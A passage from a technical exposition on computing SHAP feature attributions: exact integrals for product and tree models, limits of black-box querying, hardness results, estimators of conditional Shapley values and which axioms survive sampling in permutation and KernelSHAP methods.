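The coefficients depend on the thresholds, the input and the distribution of the features, but not on the leaf values, so refitting the leaf values without changing the splits requires no new integration. The formula also shows how uncertainty about a leaf's value affects the scores. For example, if w_A could be anywhere between 9 and 11, φ_1 would be between 5.425 and 6.475.

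The values v(S) also reduce to one-dimensional integrals when the model is a product f(x) = g_1(x_1)g_2(x_2)…g_M(x_M) and the features are independent. Let a_j = g_j(x_j) be factor j at the input and b_j = E[g_j(X_j)] be its average. Then v(S) is the product of a_j over the known features and b_j over the missing ones, so M integrals are enough to compute all 2^M values of v.

There is also a way to avoid going through the coalitions. Imagine that each player enters the room at a random time, uniform between 0 and 1. All orders of entry are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If player i enters at time t, each other player is already there with probability t, independently of the rest. For a product model this gives

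φ_i = (a_i − b_i) ∫ Π_{j≠i} [ b_j + t(a_j − b_j) ] dt, with t running from 0 to 1

For x_1x_2 at (0.8, 0.6), the first score is 0.3 times the integral of 0.5 + 0.1t, or 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, as before. Heidari and Rabusseau credit Owen with the general version of this formula, which holds for any v. They point out that the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1, so finitely many evaluations determine it. Gaussian quadrature, a standard integration rule, uses k well-chosen points to integrate polynomials of degree up to 2k − 1 exactly. For 40 features, 20 points can therefore replace a sum over 550 billion coalitions.

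*QuadraSHAP* (2026) treats weighted sums of products, with separate factors for present and missing features. It calls a computation ε-exact if its scores are within a chosen tolerance ε of the true ones, apart from rounding error. This standard is sensible for continuous models because exact answers often contain numbers such as e or √2, which a computer has to round anyway.

Support vector machines with a product kernel are sums of this kind. They compare x with stored training points, and each comparison is a product with one factor per feature. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computes the exact scores of all features for these models in time that grows with the square of the number of features. It sets the factor of a missing feature to 1, so it needs no integrals or background distribution.

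But this rule defines a different game from marginal SHAP. For x_1x_2 at (0.8, 0.6), it sets v to 1 with nothing known, 0.8 and 0.6 with one feature known, and 0.48 with both. The attributions are −0.16 and −0.36, whereas marginal SHAP gives 0.165 and 0.065. Both features appear to lower the output because the starting point is 1 instead of the average output of 0.25. For a kernel whose factors are at most 1, such as the Gaussian kernel, the rule treats a missing feature as a perfect match with every training point.

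The formulas for marginal SHAP also require the distribution of the features, which an analyst rarely knows. Suppose x_1 in the product example has the density 2x_1 instead of a uniform one, so that its mean is 2/3. The base value rises to 1/3, and both features get a SHAP value of about 0.073. An analyst who assumed a uniform distribution would wrongly report that x_1 matters two and a half times as much as x_2, even after solving the integral exactly. Dependence between the features also makes the integrals harder. For a tree, marginal SHAP then requires the probability that several features fall into their intervals at the same time, which generally has no simple formula even for correlated normal features.

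### When one can only run the model

Some users can only choose a model's inputs and observe its outputs, for example through a company's online service. With only this access, no method that stops after finitely many queries can return exact marginal or conditional SHAP values for every model of continuous features.

Suppose a method queries f at n points and then reports its scores. Some small region with positive probability contains neither x nor any of the n points. Let f* be a model that equals f outside this region and has a bump inside it. If we run the method on f*, the first query returns the same answer, so the method chooses the same second point, and so on. It reports the same scores for both models. But the bump changes the average output, and by local accuracy the exact scores must sum to f(x) − E[f(X)]. The exact scores for f and f* therefore have different sums, so the method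 is wrong about at least one of the two models.

For x_1x_2, suppose that no query falls into the square where both features are between 0.1 and 0.2. Add a pyramid-like bump that is 100 high in the middle of the square and falls to zero at its edges:

| Model | v(nothing known) | v(x_1 known) | v(x_2 known) | v(both known) | x_1 gets | x_2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1x_2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.165 | 0.065 |
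| x_1x_2 with the bump | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The bump covers 1% of the inputs but doubles the base value and changes the sign of the second score. More queries make the gaps smaller, but a narrower bump can have the same effect if it is taller. A grid of a million points still leaves squares with sides of about 0.001, and a bump a million high inside one of them would be enough.

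The argument fails if there are finitely many inputs, because a method can query them all and so cannot miss a bump. With 20 yes-or-no features, this takes 1,048,576 queries. The argument also fails for baseline SHAP, which depends on the model's output at only 2^M inputs. Choosing the queries at random does not make exact computation possible, since they will probably miss a small enough bump.

Researchers in numerical integration use this argument to prove lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) describes the usual form, a "fooling function" that is zero at every sampled point and has the largest possible integral. Every method must give the same answer for this function and its negative, so its error on one of them is at least as large as the integral.

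An error bound needs some assumption that limits the bump. A limit on the model's slope does this, because a bump in a narrow gap then cannot rise far. Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, reports a theorem from 1971 for functions of d features between 0 and 1 whose output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. With n = m^d queries, the smallest error that a deterministic method can guarantee is

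d / (2d + 2) × 1/m

A regular grid with m points per feature, with equal weight on each output, achieves this. To guarantee that v(∅) is correct to within 0.01 for such a model, one therefore needs the following numbers of queries:

| Features | Grid points per feature | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 34 | 1,156 |
| 5 | 42 | About 131 million |
| 10 | 46 | About 4 × 10^16 |

If every v(S) is correct to within δ, each marginal contribution is off by at most 2δ. The Shapley weights sum to 1, so the scores are also off by at most 2δ.

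The model x_1x_2 can be twice as steep as this theorem allows, so 1,156 queries guarantee an error below 0.02. A grid with a single point, (0.5, 0.5), already gives the exact average of 0.25. A method can therefore return the exact answer by luck, but a user who sees only the outputs cannot confirm that it is exact with any number of queries.

As the required precision increases, the number of queries grows more slowly for smoother models. If all partial derivatives up to order k are bounded, Novak gives the best possible error with n queries and d features as proportional to n^(−k/d). For fixed d, this error shrinks faster when k is larger, but the constant of proportionality depends on d and k. The 2012 paper proves that, for functions with bounded derivatives up to any fixed order, the number of queries needed for a given error still grows faster than exponentially with d. *The Curse of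 Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables* (2010) proves that deterministic methods need exponentially many queries in d even when the function is known to be monotone (as when a credit score never falls as income rises) or convex.

Random sampling avoids this growth. If the root-mean-square output of the model is at most 1, averaging its outputs at n random inputs gives a root-mean-square error of at most 1/√n, however many features there are. With 10,000 queries this bound is 0.01, even for ten features, where a grid needs 4 × 10^16 queries. The bound applies only to the typical error, so a particular sample can have a larger one. For the bump above, 100 random inputs have a 37% chance of all missing the square, while 1,000 have a chance of less than 0.01%.

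Sampling can also take advantage of smoothness. Novak describes a method that uses half of its queries to build a simple approximation of the model, which it integrates exactly. It uses the other half to estimate the average difference between the model and the approximation by random sampling. For x_1x_2, a good approximation is 0.25 + 0.5(x_1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 − 0.5), which averages 0.25. The difference is (x_1 − 0.5)(x_2 − 0.5). Its variance is 1/144, compared with 7/144 for the model, so sampling the difference gives the same precision with a seventh of the random inputs.

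### When the formula is known but the integral is hard

Knowing the model's formula removes the problem of unseen bumps in its output, but the integral may still take too long to compute. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its M features is above a threshold b, and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the possible inputs fill an M-dimensional cube. The threshold defines a hyperplane that cuts the cube, and the average output is the volume of the part where the weighted sum is above b.

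Exact SHAP values are easy to compute with two features. Let x_1 and x_2 be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let the classifier output 1 if x_1 + 2x_2 is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The line x_1 + 2x_2 = 1.5 cuts the unit square in half, so the base value is 0.5. At (0.8, 0.6) the weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1. If only x_1 = 0.8 is known, the output is 1 when x_2 is above 0.35, which has probability 0.65. If only x_2 = 0.6 is known, the output is 1 when x_1 is above 0.3, which has probability 0.7. The first feature therefore gets ½(0.15 + 0.3) = 0.225, and the second gets ½(0.2 + 0.35) = 0.275.

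An exact formula exists for any number of features. If all the weights a_1, …, a_M are positive, the volume of the part below the threshold is

1/(M! a_1a_2…a_M) × Σ (−1)^|T| max(0, b − a_T)^M

where the sum runs over all sets T of features and a_T is the total weight of the features in T. The term for the empty set gives the volume if the features had no upper limit, and the other terms correct for inputs in which some feature is above 1. In the example the formula gives (1.5² − 0.5²)/4 = 0.5. The calculation is finite and exact, but it has 2^M terms, or more than 10^15 for 50 features.

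A shortcut that works for all weights is unlikely to exist. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) cites Dyer and Frieze's 1988 proof that computing this volume is #P-hard, even for a cube cut by a single plane. By local accuracy, exact SHAP values for the classifier would give the volume, so computing them is also #P-hard.

As with logistic regression, we can avoid the difficulty by explaining the weighted sum instead of the class. At (0.8, 0.6), the first feature's score for the sum x_1 + 2x_2 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the second's is 2(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. The classifier's scores rank the two features in the opposite order, so they differ from these by more than scale. An analyst who explains the sum to save time therefore does not explain the classifier's output.

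Small whole-number weights also help, as they do for logistic regression. Each term of the volume formula depends only on T's total weight and whether T has an even or odd number of members, so we can count the sets with each total instead of listing them all. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) notes that dynamic programming, which builds up such counts one feature at a time, takes polynomial time if the weights and the threshold are small enough.

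Even an integral over a single feature can be hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues' hardness result for additive models built from neural networks also covers continuous features. Their construction uses one continuous input between 0 and 2^n − 1 to represent n binary digits. The network extracts the digits one by one and evaluates a logical formula on them, so its average output depends on how many solutions the formula has. The network is small, but its output can rise and fall exponentially many times across the input range.

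The paper also lists additive models built from boosted trees as hard, which seems wrong if each f_i is a plain sum of trees. Such a sum is constant between neighbouring thresholds and has no more thresholds than the trees have splits, so its average can be computed as a short sum.

Approximating the cut cube's volume takes much less computation than finding it exactly. Gunluk describes a deterministic algorithm whose answer is at least the true volume and at most 1 + ε times it, with a running time that grows polynomially in the number of features and in 1/ε. The algorithm enlarges the cube and estimates how many of its points with whole-number coordinates lie on the chosen side of the cut. The share of points on that side approximates the volume. This counting task is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks how many selections of items stay below a weight limit. The method also works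 for a fixed number of curved cuts if each one limits a sum of non-negative, non-decreasing and convex functions of single features.

The algorithm requires the location of the cut. Gunluk notes that when a method can only test whether a given point lies inside a general convex region, deterministic methods take exponential time to reach even modest relative accuracy. Randomised methods take polynomial time, so random sampling helps here as it does for integrals.

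Scores are built from differences between such volumes, so a small relative error in the volumes can become a large relative error in the scores. The absolute error is easier to control because no volume here is larger than 1. If every v(S) is at most 1% too high, each score is within 0.01 of its exact value. This is accurate enough to tell a score of 0.3 from a score of 0.2, but approximating every v(S) still means going through all 2^M coalitions.

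## Conditioning on the exact value of a continuous feature

In conditional SHAP, v(S) is the average output over inputs that share the known values. If a feature takes finitely many values, such as age in whole years, we can condition on an age of 42 by averaging over the 42-year-olds. But any exact value of a continuous feature has probability zero, so the usual formula for a conditional probability divides zero by zero. Marginal and baseline SHAP don't have this problem, because they insert the known values into the model and don't need other inputs that share them.

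### Zero divided by zero

The standard solution is to use densities. If p is the joint density of the features, the missing features R have the density

p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_S, x_R) / p(x_S)

given the known ones, and v(S) is the integral of the model's output weighted by this density. This amounts to conditioning on a narrow range around x_S and letting the range shrink to a point. The answer can depend on how the range shrinks, which probabilists call the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

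Suppose a lender records each applicant's income, uniform between 0 and 1, and account balance, uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of income. The model outputs the income, and we explain an applicant with an income of 0.8 and a balance of exactly 0. Knowing the balance leaves the expected income at 0.5, so the balance gets a score of 0 and the income gets 0.3.

Replacing the balance column with the ratio of balance to income changes the attributions, even though the applicant and the predictions stay the same. The applicants with a ratio of 0 are exactly those with a balance of 0. But a ratio within ε of 0 means a balance within ε times the income, which is a wider range for people with high incomes. They stay overrepresented however small ε gets, so the average income in the range approaches 2/3 instead of 1/2. The ratio therefore gets ½(2/3 − 1/2) ≈ 0.083 and the income only 0.217.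 If a zero balance had positive probability, conditioning on either column would give the same group and the same average, so v would not change.

### When no two rows share a value

An analyst usually has a table of data but doesn't know the density. The simplest estimate of v(S) averages the predictions for all rows that match x on the features in S. This is conditional SHAP under the empirical distribution, for which computing exact scores is #P-hard in general. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the case where x is one of the rows and shares no feature value with any other row.

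With nothing known, every row matches, and v(∅) is the average prediction. Once any single feature is known, x is the only row left, so v jumps to f(x). Further features change nothing. In every order, the first feature gets the whole difference f(x) − v(∅) and the others get zero. Each of the M features comes first in 1/M of the orders, so

φ_i = ( f(x) − v(∅) ) / M for every feature i

The model affects the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. All the features are interchangeable under this value function v, so no axiom fails, and checking local accuracy or symmetry would not detect the problem.

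Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients. The ten features are age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements, and the outcome is disease progression after one year. They fitted a lasso, which explained 35% of the variance and used only three features: body mass index (coefficient 399), the fifth blood measurement (291) and blood pressure (4.9).

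For a patient who is 0.05 above average in each of these three features, about one standard deviation in this data set, marginal SHAP gives body mass index 20.0, the blood measurement 14.6 and blood pressure 0.2, or about 34.7 in total. If each of the patient's values is unique in the data set, matching rows exactly gives all ten features 3.5 each, including the seven that the model ignores.

In the real data some values do repeat, so the scores differed between features. Across 20 patients, the scores for body mass index varied more than those for sex. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes all ten scores identical. For example, suppose that sex is the only one of the patient's values that other rows share, and that patients of the same sex have predictions 2 points above the overall average. Sex then contributes 2 when it comes first and nothing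 otherwise, so its score is 0.2. Adding a millionth to the patient's code for sex makes the code unique and raises the score to 3.5, although the model does not use sex.

Sundararajan and Najmi then tried smoothing, accepting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of x in every known feature instead of requiring an exact match. The scores became less sensitive to noise but changed with the width of this range. The change was visible for the second blood measurement, which the model does not use. They found no clear way to decide how much smoothing to apply.

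A rough calculation shows how quickly the matching rows run out. Assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, that the patient is average in all of them, and that there are 330 training rows. The expected number of other patients who match is then:

| Known features | Within 0.1 standard deviations | Within 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 52 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
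| 3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Correlated features would leave more matches, but with ten features, most coalitions have four or more members. For many of those coalitions, the patient would still be the only match.

### What more data can and cannot settle

More rows help only if one also assumes something about the distribution. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies confidence intervals for the average of Y given X, where Y lies between 0 and 1 and the interval must be valid for every possible distribution. If X is continuous and Y still varies once X is known, the average width of such an interval cannot shrink to zero, however many rows there are. The book *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same contrast between discrete and continuous features.

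In conditional SHAP, X stands for the known features and Y for the model's output. Lee and Barber do not discuss SHAP, and their result carries over only to models whose missing features can move the output through its whole range. For such a model, suppose the outputs in the data are scattered between 0 and 1, and no value of X occurs twice. The data are then consistent with a true v(S) that is 0.5 everywhere, but also with one that jumps between 0 and 1 from one value of X to the next. Knowing how smooth v(S) is would rule out the jumps, but knowing the exact distribution of X would not help.

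Recording features as whole numbers does not necessarily avoid the problem. Lee and Barber show that the width of the intervals depends on how many values of X it takes to cover most of the probability. The intervals can become narrow if this number is well below the square of the number of rows, but not if it is well above. With 1,000 rows, the boundary is around a million. Age in whole years has far fewer values than that, but five independent features with 100 equally common values each have ten billion equally common combinations, so a coalition of all five is as hard to condition on as a continuous feature.

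### Normal distributions and the exact case

One assumption that settles every v(S) is that the features follow a joint normal distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use it to extend Kernel SHAP, which otherwise samples the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Under this assumption the missing features are again normal once the others are known, with mean

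E[X_R | X_S = x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

Here μ contains the feature means, Σ_SS the covariances among the known features, and Σ_RS the covariances between the missing and known ones. A similar formula gives the covariance of the missing features given the known ones. The method estimates μ and Σ from the data, draws the missing features from the resulting conditional distribution, and averages the model's outputs. It works even if no two rows share a value, because every row contributes to the estimates of μ and Σ.

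If the model is linear, the draws are unnecessary, because its average output is its output at the average input. The formula then gives v(S) directly, so the conditional scores given earlier for x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3, such as 2 + ρ/2 for x_2, are exact.

The integral can also be computed exactly for some nonlinear models, because the moments of a normal distribution have formulas. For example, if x_1 and x_2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the model x_1x_2 has v = 0.8x_1² when only x_1 is known. For most other models the integral has to be approximated. In all these cases, the sum over coalitions still has to be computed.

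The scores are exact for a given μ and Σ, but an analyst has to estimate both, and the inverse of Σ_SS becomes unstable when two known features are almost perfectly correlated. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, measured the effect on a related quantity, a feature's importance across a whole data set. With 500 rows and a correlation of 0.9, intervals meant to contain the true importance 95% of the time did so only 73% and 68% of the time for the two correlated features. Larger samples did not fix this. Gnasso suggests reporting one joint importance for a group of highly correlated features.

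Few real data sets are normal. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption by converting each feature's values to a normal scale according to their rank. The method then draws the missing features on that scale and converts them back. Each feature can have any continuous distribution, but the converted features must still be jointly normal. Gnasso tested two features that violated this condition because they were most strongly linked at low values. The 95% intervals for their importance contained the true value only 80% and 88% of the time.

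### Neighbours, generated values and regression

Aas and colleagues also propose an estimator that does not assume a particular distribution. It gives the most weight to rows close to x in the known features. For row i, the squared distance and the weight are

D_i² = (x_S − x_S^i)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − x_S^i) / |S|

w_i = exp( −D_i² / 2σ² )

With one known feature, D_i is the distance in standard deviations. The method combines the known values of x with each row's values for the missing features, runs the model on each combination, and takes the weighted average of the outputs. This assumes that the missing features have similar distributions when the known features have nearby values. The bandwidth σ determines which values count as nearby.

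The result depends strongly on σ for the model x_1x_2 at the input (0.8, 0.6), with the three data rows (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3). No row has x_1 = 0.8 or x_2 = 0.6. The base value is 0.217 for every σ.

| Bandwidth σ | v(x_1 known) | v(x_2 known) | x_1 gets | x_2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.329 | 0.318 | 0.137 | 0.127 |
| Very large | 0.427 | 0.320 | 0.185 | 0.078 |

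With a bandwidth of σ = 0.1, the nearest row has nearly all the weight. With a very large σ, all rows have equal weight and the result is marginal SHAP. Changing σ even reverses the ranking of the two features. A small σ captures the dependence between features closely, but the estimate is noisy because it relies on few rows. A large σ gives a stable estimate but does not capture the dependence. Aas and colleagues choose σ with a statistical criterion or fix it at 0.1. They found that the method works well when only a few features are known, and that the normal and copula methods do better when more are known. They therefore also tried combining the methods, using neighbours for coalitions of up to three features and a normal or copula model for larger ones.

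Generative methods learn to produce plausible values for the missing features. One method fits a decision tree for each coalition to group the training rows by their known features, then draws the missing values from the group that x falls into. This assumes that rows in the same group are interchangeable. Another method, VAEAC, trains one neural network for all coalitions by hiding some features in the training rows and having the network reconstruct them. It needs enough data for the network to learn every pattern of missing features.

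Regression can estimate v(S) without modelling the missing features, because v(S) has the smallest expected squared error of all predictions of f(X) from the known features. One can train a regression model on the training rows, with the features in S as inputs and f's predictions as the target, and use its output at x_S as v(S). The regression model must be able to represent v(S) without memorising the rows. If it memorised them, it would return f(x) for every training row with unique values, which again gives the equal split of Sundararajan and Najmi.

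Training a separate regression for each coalition takes 2^M − 2 models, since the empty and full coalitions need none. A single model can cover all coalitions if its inputs also mark which features are missing, but each row has to appear in the training data once per coalition. For 1,000 rows, that is 254,000 training examples with 8 features and about 65.5 million with 16.

According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the shapr package estimates conditional Shapley values, unlike the more popular shap package.

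### How the estimators compare

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) tested all these approaches on simulated data in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They drew eight normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features, and fitted models ranging from linear to curved with interactions. In each run, they trained on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true scores as precisely as they liked, and they used all 256 coalitions to avoid sampling error.

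On normally distributed data with dependent features, the normal and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected. When Olsen and colleagues switched to a skewed distribution, the normal method did worse, and VAEAC ranked second, behind a method that assumed the correct distribution. Separate regressions improved as the correlations grew. Sampling the missing features independently worked well for uncorrelated features but was often the worst method for strongly correlated ones. In a simpler test by Aas and colleagues, with a linear model and three normal features, independent sampling was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

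The form of the regression mattered too. Separate linear regressions did very well for a linear model but poorly once the model had interactions. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up curved functions of weighted sums of the features, was more reliable. In one experiment, it also took only 100 seconds to train and half a second to explain 250 predictions, while the normal method took 37 minutes because it had to run the model millions of times.

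For real data the true scores are unknown, so Olsen and colleagues compared the estimate v̂(S) with the model's prediction on rows held out from training. The expected squared gap has two parts:

E[ (f(X) − v̂(S))² ] = E[ (f(X) − v(S))² ] + E[ (v(S) − v̂(S))² ]

The first part is the same for every method, so a smaller gap means a better estimate of v. The size of the gap does not show how far the best method is from the truth, and errors in v can cancel or add up in the scores. In the simulations, though, ranking the methods by the gap gave much the same order as ranking them by their true errors.

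*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeats the comparison with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tabular data sets. TabPFN makes predictions for a new data set without further training, so running a separate regression for every coalition takes much less computation. The table shows the average squared gap for three data sets. Abalone contains shellfish measurements whose average correlation is 0.89, and Diabetes is the data set that Sundararajan and Najmi used.

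| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Normal distribution | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Weighted neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Trees that generate values | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
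| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Separate TabPFN regressions | 1.135–1.138 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 |

The diabetes column is close to the exact case, because the model explained there is linear in the features and most of the features look roughly normal. Plain linear regression took two seconds and is practically as good as any other method. For Wine, the explained model is a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and random forests estimate its v best. Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend a normal or copula method if its assumption is nearly right, and otherwise a generative method or a regression of the same type as the explained model.

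TabPFN has the smallest gap for Abalone and Diabetes. On Wine, random forests reduce the gap by 0.074 compared with independent sampling, while TabPFN reduces it by at most 0.016, and some versions barely reduce it. The Wine results therefore do not support the published claim that TabPFN is only marginally worse than the best method on the other datasets.

On a census data set with 14 features, using separate regressions required fitting 16,382 models. Boosted trees had the smallest gap, 0.026, and took 35 days of processor time. TabPFN had a gap of 0.029 and took three days on a graphics card.

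## Which properties survive sampling and regression

Software usually estimates SHAP values from a random sample of background rows, feature orders or coalitions. The exact Shapley values of a value function v meet every condition of the corrected theorem, but estimates meet only some of them, depending on the method. The table applies to comparisons that use the same sample for both models. With a fresh sample for each model, none of these methods guarantees consistency.

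| What the method samples | Local accuracy | Null features get zero | Consistency | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rows, using every coalition | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Orders, shared by all features | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Orders, drawn separately for each feature | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Coalitions, for KernelSHAP's regression | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

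### Too few background rows

All four properties hold in the first row because the scores are exact Shapley values. But the scores are exact only for the v defined by the sampled rows, and this v can differ a lot from the one for the whole population.

For the model x_1x_2 at the input (0.8, 0.6), the exact scores are 0.165 and 0.065 when the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the background sample contains only the points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.9), v is 0.31 with nothing known, 0.52 with x_1 known, 0.24 with x_2 known and 0.48 with both known. The first feature gets ½(0.21 + 0.24) = 0.225 and the second gets ½(−0.07 − 0.04) = −0.055. These scores add up exactly to 0.48 − 0.31, as local accuracy requires, but the base value is 0.31 instead of 0.25 and the second score has the wrong sign.

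Because marginal SHAP averages baseline SHAP over the background, we can trace the error to individual rows:

| Background | x_1 gets | x_2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.15 | −0.21 |
| Both rows | 0.225 | −0.055 |
| Whole population | 0.165 | 0.065 |

Rows with x_2 above 0.6 make up 40% of the population, and any one of them gives x_2 a negative score. Each score is a sample mean, so its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. For x_2, the error is about 0.14 with two rows, 0.019 with 100 and 0.006 with 1,000. Evaluating more coalitions does not reduce this error.

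The table also shows how new samples break consistency. If an analyst explains x_1x_2 with the first row and then with the second, the score of x_2 drops from 0.10 to −0.21. A consistent method would give the same score both times because the model has not changed.

### Sampled orders

The Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over all M! orders. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes far fewer model runs. It also preserves local accuracy, however small the sample, because the features' contributions in each order add up to the right total.

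If the estimates for two models use the same sampled orders, they are weighted averages of fixed-order attributions with the same weights, so they satisfy consistency by Fisher's argument. A null feature gets exactly zero because it contributes nothing in any order. Sampling breaks only symmetry. In van Batenburg's game, which is worth 1 for either feature alone and 3 for both, each feature should get 1.5, but a sample of three orders, two of them starting with feature 1, gives 4/3 to feature 1 and 5/3 to feature 2.

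Consistency can also fail if we draw new orders for each model. In the sickness example, the score is 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both, and the revised model raises the score for both to 4. The fever contributes 5 in either model if it comes first in the order. If it comes second, it contributes −3 in the original model and −1 in the revised one. Consistency therefore requires that the fever's attribution not fall. But if we draw one order per model, the fever may come first for the original model and second for the revised one, and its estimate then falls from 5 to −1. With ten new orders per model, the estimate falls in about a quarter of comparisons, and with 100 in about 2%. Using the same random seed and the same number of orders for both models prevents this.

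The SHAP library's PermutationExplainer goes through each sampled feature order forwards and then backwards. According to SHAP's documentation, one such cycle gives exact scores if the model has no interactions among more than two features. This is because the joint effect of two features goes entirely to whichever enters later, and the backward pass reverses their order. Averaging the two passes gives each feature half the effect, as the Shapley formula requires.

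A joint effect of three features breaks this pattern. In the earlier example v = 2u_1 + 6u_12 − 3u_123, one cycle through the order 1, 2, 3 gives:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | −3 | 5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Exact | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The cycle divides the first two terms correctly. Each feature should get −1 from the last term, −3, but feature 2 is in the middle both times, so it gets 0 and the others get −1.5 each.

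A cycle evaluates the model 2(M + 1) times per background row. For 20 features and 100 rows, that is 4,200 evaluations, compared with about 100 million for all the coalitions. The scores are also exact only for the given background data, according to the documentation of *permshap*, an R function for the same method. One cycle with the two-row background above would still give x_2 a score of −0.055.

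### A separate sample for each feature

Musco and Witter (2024) write in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the first sampling methods drew different orders or coalitions for each feature. The SHAP library still offers one such method, SamplingExplainer, which extends the 2010 algorithm of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. SHAP's documentation recommends SamplingExplainer as an alternative to KernelSHAP when the background sample is large.

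Sampling orders separately for each feature can break local accuracy because the changes no longer come from the same sequence of steps. For the sickness score, we might draw an order with the fever first to score the fever, and one with the cough first to score the cough. Each symptom then gets 5, for a total of 10 instead of 2. If each comes second in its own order, the total is −6. With 100 separate orders per symptom, the total is still typically off by about 0.6.

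Null features still get a score of zero. Consistency also holds if each feature's contributions are computed over the same feature orders in both models, because its score is then a weighted average of those contributions, with the same weights in both models.

Dividing the gap equally among the features would restore the total but give null features nonzero scores. Suppose the clinic also records headaches, which the model ignores, and the three estimates are 5, 5 and 0. The gap is −8, so each score falls by 8/3, and the score for headaches becomes about −2.67.

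Separate samples for each feature do have an advantage, because some features contribute nearly the same amount in every order and need few draws. A method can then draw more samples for features whose contributions vary.

### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by fitting the explanation model to the values of many coalitions. It minimises the weighted squared error

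Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i ]²

with the weights

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With four features, for example, coalitions of one or three features have weight 1/4 and pairs have weight 1/8.

The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite, which forces φ_0 = v(∅) and local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee suggest using these two equations to eliminate two unknowns before the fit, which avoids computing with infinite weights.

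If the sum includes every coalition, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. To save time, KernelSHAP fits the regression to only a random sample of coalitions, drawn with probability proportional to π(S). The two constraints still apply, so local accuracy holds for any sample.

The other properties can fail. Take three features with v({1, 2}) = v({1, 2, 3}) = 1 and v = 0 for every other coalition. The exact scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because feature 3 never changes v. Now suppose the sample contains only the three coalitions with a single feature. Each has value 0, so KernelSHAP minimises

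φ_1² + φ_2² + φ_3²

subject to φ_1 + φ_2 + φ_3 = 1. The solution is 1/3 for each feature, including the null feature.

This also violates consistency. In a second model where every coalition is worth 0, feature 3 again contributes nothing, so its score should be the same in both models. With the same three coalitions, KernelSHAP gives it 1/3 in the first model and 0 in the second. Using the same sample for both models guarantees consistency for sampled orders but not for the regression, because a regression estimate is not an average of the feature's own contributions.

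Symmetry can also fail. If the sample contains only {1} and {3}, the best fit sets φ_1 and φ_3 to 0 and φ_2 to the full total of 1, even though features 1 and 2 are interchangeable.

### What pairing repairs

Most implementations use paired sampling, which adds each sampled coalition's complement (all the features not in it). According to Musco and Witter, Covert and Lee found in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) that this substantially improves the estimates. In the last example, the complements of {1} and {3} are {2, 3} and {1, 2}. Adding them gives exact scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

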